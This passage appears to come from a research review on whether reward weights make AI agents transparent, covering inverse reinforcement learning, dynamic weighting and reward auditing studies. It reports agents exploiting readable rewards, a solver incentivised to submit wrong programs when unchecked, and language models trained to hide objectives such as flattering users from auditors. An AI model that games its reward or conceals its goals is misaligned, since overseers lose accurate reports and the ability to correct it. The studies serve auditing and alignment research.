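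Two recent projects look at communication in the other direction. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests whether explaining a robot's uncertainty helps people give it better demonstrations, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests whether explanations help people answer a robot's questions. Both measure how well the robot recovers the right reward. A robot could improve at this without its users getting better at predicting what it will do.

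None of these studies compared how well people understood agents trained with fixed weights and agents trained with changing weights, so they don't directly test the claim that fixed weights make agents easier to understand. Researchers could test it by training both kinds of agent to a similar standard, giving observers the weights or the schedule of changes, and asking them to predict what each agent would do in new situations. If fixed weights only helped observers say what the agent had been rewarded for, they would improve reward transparency but not objective transparency.

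### Explaining a reward by comparing outcomes

If the reward is a neural network, it may have no readable weights. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain such a reward with pairs of short action sequences that start from the same situation. In their illustration, a car that drives straight ahead gets a reward of 4, while one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. The reward might penalise swerving itself or being close to the other lane, and a person would need more pairs to find out which.

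The method chooses pairs by a weighted score for six qualities, including how similar the two sequences are and how much their rewards differ. It normalises each quality using the lowest and highest values found in randomly generated pairs.

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network stood in for the human reader. It was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-designed measurements, and then predicted the rewards for new sequences. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36 per cent of the variation.

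This result is hard to apply to people, who are unlikely to study 800 pairs but know things about fires and rescues that the network did not. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the explanations help people and tested only one learned reward in one environment.

### Finding mistakes before the agent meets them

Explanations can also reveal mistakes in a learned reward that its training data would not. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs without people. The car may learn to stop for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, because all three rules fit the data.

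In this method, a tester requests an explanation of the program's reward in a familiar situation, such as a car meeting a person with a dog. If the explanation gives the dog little importance, the tester can see that the car might not stop for a dog alone. The tester then picks the better of two alternative explanations, and the program updates its reward.

For a linear reward, one kind of explanation lists the weights, because increasing a component by 1 changes the total by that component's weight. A tester who could supply the correct list would determine the reward with a single explanation, but could also have written the reward directly. It is more realistic to have the tester choose between explanations. Under idealised assumptions, each choice halves the remaining possibilities, so seven choices rule out about 99 per cent of them. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions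 may not hold in practice.

Another kind of explanation, a saliency map, shows the size of each component's influence but not its direction. With three components, this leaves up to 2³ = 8 combinations of plus and minus signs. In the dog-walking simulation, missing signs made the results worse than having no explanations at all:

| Source of the reward | Average reward of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
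| Ranked demonstrations only | −4.19 |
| With explanations that show direction | −2.01 |
| With explanations that show only size | −15.6 |
| True reward | −2.00 |

In another of the five simulated tasks, an agent had to collect coins and avoid enemies. Their colours were fixed in the training data but could change in the test. Without explanations, the learned reward led to a policy that collected an average of 0, compared with a possible 29.34. With explanations, the average was between 28.3 and 29.3. More demonstrations eventually stopped helping, because they contained no new kinds of situation.

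These are large improvements, but the paper reports no human participants. Its tests show what correct feedback could achieve, but they don't measure how often people would notice a wrong explanation.

### Exploiting a readable reward

An agent exploits its reward when it earns it in a way the designers did not intend. Readers can sometimes see the opportunity in the weights. In GRACE-DS, an agent with a useless model but perfect scores for planning and code quality would earn 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 before penalties. One that scored 0.6 for performance but only 0.2 for each of the others would earn less, 0.33 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.42. The same kind of arithmetic revealed driving rewards that scored a crash above staying parked, but we cannot use it to tell how likely an agent is to exploit its reward.

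Tsymbalov and colleagues tested this by telling agents to maximise the reward. They measured each model's real quality on hidden data, using a scale where 0 matches a simple baseline and 1 matches a strong reference model. Attempts with no valid score counted as 0. In the best workflow, agents with ordinary instructions averaged 0.754. Telling agents to maximise the reward lowered the average to 0.704, or to 0.715 when they also knew the names of the criteria. The reward rose by only 0.003 in one of these versions and 0.014 in the other.

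In a harsher test, the researchers told agents to care only about reward and deliberately not to solve the task. Across 120 attempts, both reward and quality were lower than in matching attempts with ordinary instructions. This is encouraging, but in 10 of 40 combinations of model and task, the agents gained some reward that the checks did not detect.

The reward was misleading even when nobody asked the agents to exploit it. Of the seven workflows, the one with the highest average reward (0.647) had the lowest average quality (0.527). Its agents built good models on the attempts that received a score, averaging 0.762. But only 69 per cent of attempts ended in a valid submission, and the reward did not reflect how much the failed attempts lowered average quality.

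None of the 15 sets of weights that the researchers tested made the reward a reliable guide to the quality of an agent's final model. They rescored 3,360 completed attempts under each set and measured how closely the reward that agents earned during their work correlated with the final quality of their models. The average within-task correlation was 0.176 with the original weights and ranged from 0.050 to 0.239 across all the sets.

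How closely reward seems to track quality also depends on how the correlation is calculated. Within tasks, the final reward, which includes the score for the submitted model, had an average correlation with quality of about 0.30. Across workflow averages, its correlation with the quality of scored attempts was 0.87. When the researchers pooled individual attempts, its correlation with overall quality was slightly negative, because tasks differ in the reward and quality agents tend to achieve. A developer could report only the most favourable figure without stating anything false.

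Rescoring old attempts cannot show how agents would have behaved under different weights, so the researchers also ran new attempts with one model on five tasks. Average quality was 0.521 under the original weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 under the others, with no clear overall difference from the original. Even when the reward gave no weight to performance, average quality was 0.529. Anyone predicting the agents' behaviour from the weights would have been misled.

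The researchers prompted these agents but did not train them on the reward. The weights would probably affect behaviour much more in an agent trained at length to maximise the reward, and such an agent would also have more chances to find exploits. GRACE-DS therefore shows that a readable reward can be a poor guide to both quality and behaviour, but it does not measure how badly a trained agent would exploit that reward.

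### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as did the agent described earlier that learned to reach the end of a level instead of collecting the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and the formula for a policy's value, w · μ, shows why the weights cannot reveal it.

Suppose a hospital sends every patient with a growing tumour to scanner A and everyone else to scanner B. One policy treats patients whose tumours are growing, and another treats patients who come from scanner A. The two policies make the same decision for every patient during training, so they have the same feature expectations μ and equal value under any weights. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the right policy, even if the weights are held constant or better ones are chosen.

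At a second hospital that assigns scanners at random, half the patients with growing tumours are scanned on scanner B, and the second policy leaves them untreated. It also treats half the patients whose tumours are stable.

A few exceptions in training may not be enough to prevent this. If the scanner label matches the state of the tumour for 98 per cent of patients, the second policy makes the wrong decision for the other 2 per cent. If each wrong decision adds a loss of 0.3, the average loss is only 0.006 per patient. When the scanner label is much easier to learn from than the tumour measurements, the agent may still learn the second policy.

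In the coin-and-enemy simulation of Mahmud and colleagues, the learned reward was wrong, so a tester could find the mistake by examining the reward. In the scanner example, the reward is right and the mistake is in the policy, so an inspector could check every weight, scale and component without finding it.

The published weights are still useful when the agent works in new situations. If the agent keeps scoring well on the published reward but doctors object to its decisions, the reward probably leaves out something that matters. If its score drops while it continues to act consistently, it may be pursuing a different goal. A drop can also mean that the new cases are harder, so the engineer needs to test the agent on cases where the two goals lead to different decisions, which here are patients with growing tumours scanned by scanner B. But the engineer has to suspect the scanner first,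 and the agent could have learned to rely on something else, such as which doctor referred the patient.

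## What is lost when the weights cannot move?

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for benefit and safety. With a weight of w on benefit and 1 − w on safety, their weighted scores are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the two extreme policies beats the balanced one. An engineer who wants the balanced policy cannot get it with any fixed weights.

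All three policies are on the Pareto front, which means that if one does worse than another on one objective, it does better on the other. Maximising a fixed linear reward can find only part of this front. It cannot find policies that lie in a dent in the front, as the balanced one does here, because a neighbouring policy always has a higher total reward, whatever the weights.

This matters if people care about each episode, but not if they care only about averages. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose which of the two extreme policies to follow. Its average is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced policy on both objectives, but each episode serves only one objective. In a hospital, half the patients would get all the benefit with no safety, and the other half would get the reverse.

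Changing the weights does not make the balanced policy in the dent optimal either, because the reward is linear at every moment and one of the extremes is still the best policy. Changing weights could leave the agent at the balanced policy only if they steered it there during training and training stopped before it reached an extreme.

An engineer can solve this particular problem by replacing the weighted sum of the two scores with a different fixed reward, the smaller of the agent's two totals at the end of each episode. The extremes and the coin-tosser then earn 0, and the balanced policy earns 0.45. People can read this rule as easily as a pair of weights, but the agent gets no reward until the episode ends.

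### Weights that follow the agent's progress

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the limits of linear rewards to argue for changing the weights while a language model trains. It also gives the more practical reason that a model learns some objectives faster than others. With constant weights, training effort still goes to the easy objectives after the model has learned them.

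They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on mathematics problems. Simple rules scored each answer 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared two dynamic methods with three sets of fixed weights: one favoured accuracy, one treated the objectives equally, and one favoured conciseness and clarity.

The first method uses hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the best policies so far match or beat. In the opening example, measured from (0, 0), the two extremes cover an area of 0, and finding the balanced policy adds 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The method multiplies the whole weighted reward by

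0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(increase in hypervolume)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. Finding the balanced policy would therefore raise the multiplier from 0.5 to about 0.80. The multiplier applies equally to every answer in the next training step, so it changes how hard the model learns from that step but leaves the ratio between the weights alone.

The multiplier should have almost no effect in GRPO, one of the training algorithms. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its usual form, divides by the group's standard deviation. A multiplier shared by all the answers cancels out, unless the reward includes a term it does not multiply. Yet average accuracy under GRPO rose from 0.832 to 0.850 with the accuracy-focused weights and fell from 0.832 to 0.825 with the equal ones. Differences of this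 size may therefore be due to chance.

The second method does change the ratio. It starts with equal weights and, at each step, works out the gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve that objective. The update is

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(c × gradient for this objective · sum of all the gradients)

where c sets the speed of change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for conciseness. Their sum is (3, 1), so the products are 6, 3 and 1. With c = 0.1, the weights move from a third each to about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. Accuracy gains because its gradient is large and points the same way as the gradient for clarity.

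In the experiment, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight moved to accuracy. The first four rows below come from the test of this method under GRPO, and the last comes from the hypervolume experiment, which used different training settings. Each figure is an average over the best checkpoints of a run.

| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy | Response length | Clarity |
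|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed: equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed: 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed: 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, other settings | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

The gradient-based method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy and gave much shorter answers. Averaged over three training algorithms, it also reached its best checkpoints about six steps sooner than the fixed weights, which took about 70. But fixed weights did almost as well in the last row, so changing the learning-rate schedule and other settings made about as much difference as changing the weights. The advantage was clearer with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, where the gradient-based method's accuracy was 0.802, compared with 0.764 for the best fixed weights in the same test.

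Someone examining the model trained with the hypervolume method could still learn the intended trade-off from the chosen reward weights, because they never changed. For the gradient-based method, they would need the log, and could easily mistake a conciseness weight of 0.2 for a low priority. The model with that weight wrote shorter answers than the one trained in the same test with a conciseness weight of 0.375. The weight fell because conciseness was easy for the model to learn, not because anyone had decided that it mattered less.

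Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the learning rates add up to a finite total. An inspector could use this limit before training, but it can be too loose to rule out much. For three objectives, with gradients no longer than 1 and a total of 1 (after dividing by the method's regularisation factor), it allows one weight to grow to about 400 times another.

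### A controller that chooses among preset rewards

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for changing rewards on two agents affecting each other. One language model, the solver, writes a program or abstains. Another, the auditor, either writes a test meant to expose a bug or declines to.

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for catching a wrong program, loses 1 for flagging a correct one and loses 0.1 for each check. If a fraction p of programs are correct, its average reward per check is (1 − p) − p − 0.1 = 0.9 − 2p, which is negative once more than 45 per cent of programs are correct. Suppose also that the solver gains an extra 0.5 for a plausible wrong program and loses 2 if caught. Submitting wrong programs then raises the solver's average reward whenever the auditor checks fewer than a quarter of them.

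As the solver improves, the auditor has less reason to check, and when the auditor stops checking, the solver has more reason to bluff. These incentives balance when exactly 45 per cent of answers are correct and 25 per cent are checked, but the agents will not generally settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards as the agents adapt.

The designers first write down how much they value each outcome:

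| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed | −1.0 |

The agents train on one of eight preset reward profiles, not on this table. The profiles differ in such things as the reward for abstaining and the penalty for missing a bug. After each round of training, the controller measures the agents' behaviour against the table and updates its estimate for the profile it has just used. It then draws a random score around each profile's estimate, with more spread for profiles it has used less, and picks the profile with the highest score.

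Agarwal and colleagues ran 80 rounds with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. They measured hallucination as the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program. With the controller, this share fell from 0.619 to 0.286. It ended at 0.598 with the default profile held constant, at 0.608 with a simple right-or-wrong reward, and at 0.622 when the solver trained alone.

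Part of this improvement came from abstaining more often, which can by itself cut hallucination to almost nothing. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining abstained on 97.5 per cent of samples and had a hallucination rate of 0.010. The controller's solver was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, it failed on 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent of all problems.

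On 400 problems from a different benchmark, the hallucination rate was 0.5675 with the controller and 0.84 with the right-or-wrong reward. But the controller's solver abstained so often that it scored worse in the designers' own table than the model did before this training.

The fixed rewards were also weak baselines. Under the default profile, an auditor that always stayed silent could never lose reward, and by round 46 the auditor was silent 99.7 per cent of the time. An inspector could have found that fault by reading the profile. The researchers did not report holding each of the other seven profiles constant, and they ran each method only once. The controller never settled on one profile. It used each between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates for them ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, so rotating through the profiles on a published timetable might have worked as well.

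Someone examining the final model could learn a good deal from the value table, which stayed constant throughout. When nobody checks, attempting a problem is worth p − (1 − p), where p is the chance that the program is correct. Abstaining is worth 0.1, so attempting is better only if p is above 55 per cent. Changing the value of a missed bug to −0.5 would lower the threshold to 40 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues say they mean the values more as a ranking than as exact amounts, but the controller uses the exact amounts. All eight profiles could also be checked before training, but none of them would be the final model's objective, because each round started from habits learned in earlier rounds.

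### Scaling a learned reward by difficulty

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines learned rewards with a changing multiplier. The researchers collected 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories, such as privacy and physical harm, and prompted the language model to write short reasoning followed by a refusal. For each category, they then used a form of maximum-likelihood IRL to train a neural network to score these demonstrations above the model's own responses. The demonstrations came from a model following the researchers' template, so the learned rewards reflect that template rather than the priorities of observed people.

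The researchers then froze the seven networks and trained the model with GRPO. They multiply the result for each prompt by a difficulty coefficient after GRPO has rescaled the rewards, so the coefficient does not cancel out. One factor in it is

σ(difference for this prompt) / σ(average difference in the category)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve, and the difference measures how far the model's response is from the demonstration. If the average difference is 0.3, a difference of 0.6 gives a factor of about 1.12 and a difference of 0 gives about 0.87. The other factor compares the category's average reward gap with and without outliers.

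| Model and test | GRPO with an ordinary reward | Learned rewards, no scaling | Learned rewards with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety under attack (0 to 1) | 0.811 | 0.892 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 82.4% | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B, safety under attack (0 to 1) | 0.516 | 0.596 | 0.880 |
| Qwen-2-7B, school mathematics | 82.9% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because the first method also learned from different data. Scaling helped both models, and the improvement in Qwen's safety is surprisingly large for such a mild adjustment. If differences run from 0 to 1, the factor above can make one prompt count at most about 1.5 times as much as another in the same category.

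The coefficient is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't change which response earns more. A reader could still test the frozen networks to find out what they reward, but they contain no list of weights. Cheng and colleagues say in one passage that a larger coefficient marks an easier prompt, but in another that the method concentrates on the hardest cases. The formula gives more influence to prompts where the model's response is furthest from the demonstration.

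### Giving people the controls

Another approach is to train one policy for many sets of weights and let people choose the weights afterwards. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, call their version behaviour shaping. The policy takes the weights as input alongside its observations. Each training episode uses new, randomly drawn weights to calculate the agent's reward, so the agent learns how to behave under each setting.

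The study used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI agent cook and deliver soup together. Both earn 1 for each delivery. The agent also earns or loses an adjustable amount whenever it puts an onion in a pot, plates a soup or delivers one itself. Players can set these weights to "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) or "Encourage" (+1), with one control for both plating and delivery. If a player sets this shared control to "Discourage", the agent gets 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for plating and delivering a soup, so it should leave that job to the player.

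In a first experiment, 59 people played with this agent (with its weights set to 0) and with an agent trained in the standard way, by playing with copies of itself. Teams with the adjustable agent scored higher in four of the five kitchens. Training for many settings did not seem to make the agent a worse partner, and probably helped by exposing it to more varied partners.

In a second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the adjustable agent. They could set the weights of one, could see but not change the weights of another, and knew nothing about the weights of the third. After each round they rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than for the partner with hidden weights, after adjusting for the score and other factors:

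| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shown but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Weights set by the player | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Most of the increase in predictability came from seeing the weights. In a direct comparison of the two versions with visible weights, adjusted for how closely the partner seemed to follow its settings, control over them made no detectable difference to predictability. It still made the partner seem more effective and enjoyable. This supports publishing weights, whether or not they can change. But people rated how predictable their partner felt, and nobody tested whether they could predict its next move.

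In three of the five kitchens, players tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, even when other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that players were giving up some performance for a more predictable partner. Players also gave lower ratings when the agent seemed to ignore its settings, particularly when they had chosen those settings themselves. A policy that takes weights as inputs may not have learned to follow them.

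An earlier method, *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), adjusts the weights by asking a person questions. It first uses IRL to learn a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations. It then treats these rewards as components and, as in CRED, uses the person's comparisons to update a distribution over the weights. Between questions, the agent trains on the average weights.

In one simulation, an agent had 75 steps to escort six lost people to safety and to spend time at a fire extinguisher. The extinguisher reward was written by hand, and the rescue reward came from 50 demonstrations. Simulated answers always put saving more people first. After 10 questions the agent consistently saved everyone, and after 25 it also spent nearly the maximum possible time at the extinguisher.

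The weights in MORAL change in response to someone's stated preferences, so each change can be traced to an answer. A reader could examine both the final weights and the 25 comparisons behind them. However, the learned components are still neural networks, and no setting of the weights would produce the balanced policy from the start of this section. Behaviour shaping could not produce that policy either, because each setting defines another linear reward.

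*HAVA* (2025) scales the task reward by the agent's record of complying with norms. Suppose each delivery is worth 10, and breaking a norm gains an extra 2 but cuts the agent's record from 1.0 to 0.9. The agent then loses 1 on each delivery until its record recovers, so breaking the norm earns more reward overall if recovery takes one delivery, but less if it takes five. People could read the scaling rule before training, but they would also need to know how quickly the record recovers to work out the penalty for breaking a norm.

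### Constancy or transparency?

These experiments give some evidence that constant weights reduce performance, but little evidence that readable weights do. A team could log and publish every number that changes in them. The least readable parts are the learned reward networks, and Cheng and colleagues' networks were just as opaque without the scaling.

People lose the chance to object to the weights before training if the gradient-based method or the controller sets them, and a log cannot restore that chance. The gradient-based weights also stop expressing priorities, because they depend on how fast the model learns. A team could avoid this second problem by keeping a constant statement of what it values, like Agarwal and colleagues' table, and treating the changing weights as a training aid, as Knox and colleagues proposed for driving.

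Researchers could test how much of the performance lost by fixing the weights is unavoidable. They would take the sequence of weights that a dynamic method chose in one run and use it as a fixed schedule to train a new model. They would train another model on the average of those weights, held constant. If the constant average did as well as the dynamic method, the original fixed weights were badly chosen. If only the schedule did as well, the weights would have to change during training, but people could still read all of them beforehand. If both did worse, the weights would have to respond to the particular model in training, so people could not read them all in advance.

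## Can inverse reinforcement learning reveal an agent's objective after training?

If an auditor could infer the reward weights from a trained agent's behaviour, it would matter less whether anyone had fixed and published them in advance. Such an audit would also aim to make the agent's objective transparent, because it would study the decisions the agent makes after training.

Researchers have tried this on language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a network called a reward model learns to score responses, usually from comparisons people make between them, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores. The reward model contains no readable list of reward weights, so even its developers may not know exactly what it rewards.

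### Recovering a reward from text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested IRL on models whose reward they already knew. They trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from what the models wrote.

They treat the prompt and the text so far as the situation, each new word or word fragment as an action, and a whole response as a trajectory. The components are the response's hidden representation h, a list of numbers that the original network computes as it processes the text. The recovered reward is w · h + b, where b is a constant. The method finds the weights from pairs of responses:

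1. Collect responses to the same prompt from the model before and after RLHF.
2. Compute h for both responses.
3. Subtract the reward of the "before" response from the reward of the "after" response, and call the difference x.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce a loss, which is −x if x is positive and −2x if x is negative. Return to step 3.

If the "after" response scores 3 and the "before" response scores 1, the loss is −2. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 4, because a pair in the wrong order counts double. This is a form of maximum-margin IRL, which fits weights to make the margin between the expert and the alternatives as wide as possible.

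The constant b cancels out of x, so training on pairs with this loss cannot determine the threshold between toxic and non-toxic text. Once the weights put every pair in the right order, scaling them up always improves the fit, as with the doctor who always follows policy B. Their size therefore depends on when training stops.

The only alternative in these pairs is the model before RLHF, so the weights describe what RLHF changed. A preference the model already had, such as one for grammatical sentences, would not show up. The weights are also hard to interpret because the components are unnamed numbers inside a network.

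### How well the recovered reward matched

The two models had 70 million and 410 million parameters, very small by current standards. Joselowitz and colleagues used 1,500 sentences for training and 500 for testing, half of them toxic. They report that the recovered rewards classified toxicity with 84.2 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger one.

Those figures compare the recovered reward with the dataset's labels. An auditor would want to know how well it matches the reward used in training. For the larger model, the two rewards classified 72.0 per cent of the test sentences the same way. The detailed results imply this breakdown, in which the recovered reward's accuracy is 84.6 per cent, somewhat below the headline figure:

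| | Training reward right | Training reward wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered reward right | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| Recovered reward wrong | 13.4% | 2.0% |

The training reward misclassified 16.6 per cent of the sentences, but the recovered reward repeated only about one in eight of those mistakes. If two classifiers this accurate made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 73 per cent of sentences. The method therefore seems to have learned what toxic text looks like in general but not the particular faults of this reward, which an auditor would most want to find.

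Some of the disagreement arises because the two rewards have different cutoffs for toxicity. The recovered reward labelled about 61 per cent of the sentences toxic, and the training reward about 36 per cent. Comparing how the two rewards rank sentences would avoid this problem. In a toy experiment with short sentences that each described something with one adjective, the rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match.

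Joselowitz and colleagues also found that several rewards fitted about equally well. They saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller model, and eight of these had similarly high scores but very different sizes. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They consider this variety a strength because it offers several plausible interpretations. For an auditor, it is another case of partial identifiability, and 60 snapshots of one training run probably include only some of the rewards that would fit.

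A further test used the recovered rewards to train new models. The smaller model's rate of toxic responses fell from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent with the original reward and to 6.2 per cent with the recovered one. The larger model's rate fell only slightly with either reward, from 23.7 per cent to 22.2 per cent with the original and 22.3 per cent with the recovered one, so its results are weak evidence that the recovered reward works as well as the original.

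When the original RLHF had barely changed the smaller model's behaviour, the method failed, labelling every test sentence non-toxic. A published reward would still have shown what the developers were trying to achieve.

### Reporting uncertainty about the reward

Several of the same researchers developed a Bayesian version in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The method estimates a probability distribution over the weights from the same kind of pairs, which it divides into five rounds, using each round's distribution as the prior for the next.

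The recovered reward ranked the "after" response higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a toxicity-trained model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. In a second task, where training rewarded helpfulness, the figure was about 73 per cent for both models.

Bou and colleagues argue that the five rounds reduce the ambiguity. The logarithm of the distribution's volume fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five, while accuracy stayed about the same. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same result however the data are divided into rounds, so the narrower distribution must come from extra data or from their approximation.

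The approximation treats the weights as independent of one another, which can hide the ambiguity it is meant to measure. In the earlier example, the doctor's patients always had equal nausea and fatigue, so the data could reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the analyst starts with a variance of 1 for each weight, the correct variance for each never falls below 0.5, however much data arrives, because one weight can rise as the other falls. The approximation in effect measures how far one weight could move while the other stays fixed, so it could give a variance of 0.01 when the correct value was still 0.50.

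Training new models on the recovered rewards gives better evidence. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing meaningless fragments. Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the true reward. More data clearly improved the reward, regardless of how the reported volume is interpreted.

An auditor can also use the distribution to spot unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty in a response's reward and its distance from the training data. Much of this follows from the formula, because the variance of a linear reward grows with the squares of the components. In a more informative test, they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts. Responses to these prompts had higher uncertainty than responses to clean prompts about 87 per cent of the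 time, compared with about 56 per cent for an ordinary toxicity score, where 50 per cent is chance.

### Naming objectives from saved checkpoints

A developer who has the reward model and the checkpoints saved during training can produce a more readable result. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, break the reward into a short weighted list of objectives described in plain language. Their method repeats these steps:

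1. Find prompts where the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how responses to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Select the description that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. Keep it only if other language models can score responses consistently from the description and the average score follows a smooth trend during training.

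A fitted formula then gives each objective a weight. For one public reward model intended to encourage helpfulness, the objectives included specific and clear advice (0.35), longer responses (0.27) and greater willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Developers might never have thought to look for the last one.

To test the method, Chen and colleagues built rewards from three known objectives, recovered a list of weights for each, and trained new models on the lists. These models earned more than 90 per cent of the true reward earned by models trained on it directly. But this measure doesn't subtract what a model earned before training. If a model started at 0.60 and training on the true reward raised it to 0.80, a score of 0.72 would count as 90 per cent, though it is only 60 per cent of the improvement. The measure also compares the rewards that policies earn rather than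 the weights themselves, and earlier examples showed that a policy can do well under a reward with wrong weights.

In one study, participants saw example responses and chose which of four objectives they illustrated. They were right 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25.5 per cent when the examples were chosen at random. In another study, participants picked which of four models behaved most like the original. They chose the model trained on the recovered list 35.6 per cent of the time, more often than any other. Both results are better than chance (25 per cent), but they suggest that the named objectives were hard to recognise in individual responses.

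The researchers also ran the method 34 times on a reward for helpfulness. In 58.8 per cent of runs, it listed an objective that a language model judged to be misaligned, compared with 44.1 per cent for a version restricted to 15 objectives written in advance. A single run that finds no misaligned objective is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Using intermediate checkpoints seemed to help, though four runs of each version are too few to be sure. The full method found the important misaligned behaviours in three of four runs, while a version that compared only the first and last models found them in one of four.

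### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

Other researchers train a model to have a secret objective and then ask auditors to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of test repeatable with 56 models and an automated investigator. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained further to avoid admitting it.

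The investigator is a language model that questions each target and then submits ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised that share to 58.0 per cent.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group, where models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, where models had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group best resembles future models. They also warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be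 easier to find than ones that develop more gradually.

The scoring is also generous, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. An auditor of a real model would have to work out which of the ten guesses to believe. One tool, which altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

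These audits aim to describe a behaviour, not to measure its weight relative to anything else. Even a correct finding that a model flatters users would not show how much accuracy the model would give up to do so.

### Asking the model for its weights

A language model can also answer questions about its own priorities. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five ways, including size and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100. The models trained on 50 choices per character but never saw the weights.

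The researchers then gave the models new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights they were using. This is a simple relative of IRL, with named components and single decisions. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their weights. The table shows correlations:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inferred from choices, and the characters' true weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
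| Weights the model reported, and weights inferred from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports from the original model, and weights inferred from choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The first row is the most encouraging result here for recovering weights from behaviour. The components had names, and the researchers could ask for as many choices as they wanted. The remaining error could come from the models' imperfect learning or from estimating five weights with only 50 choices per character.

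The reports were less accurate, but the models could not have guessed random weights from common sense, as the last row shows. Training on accurate reports also helped with choices the researchers had not trained the models to make, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

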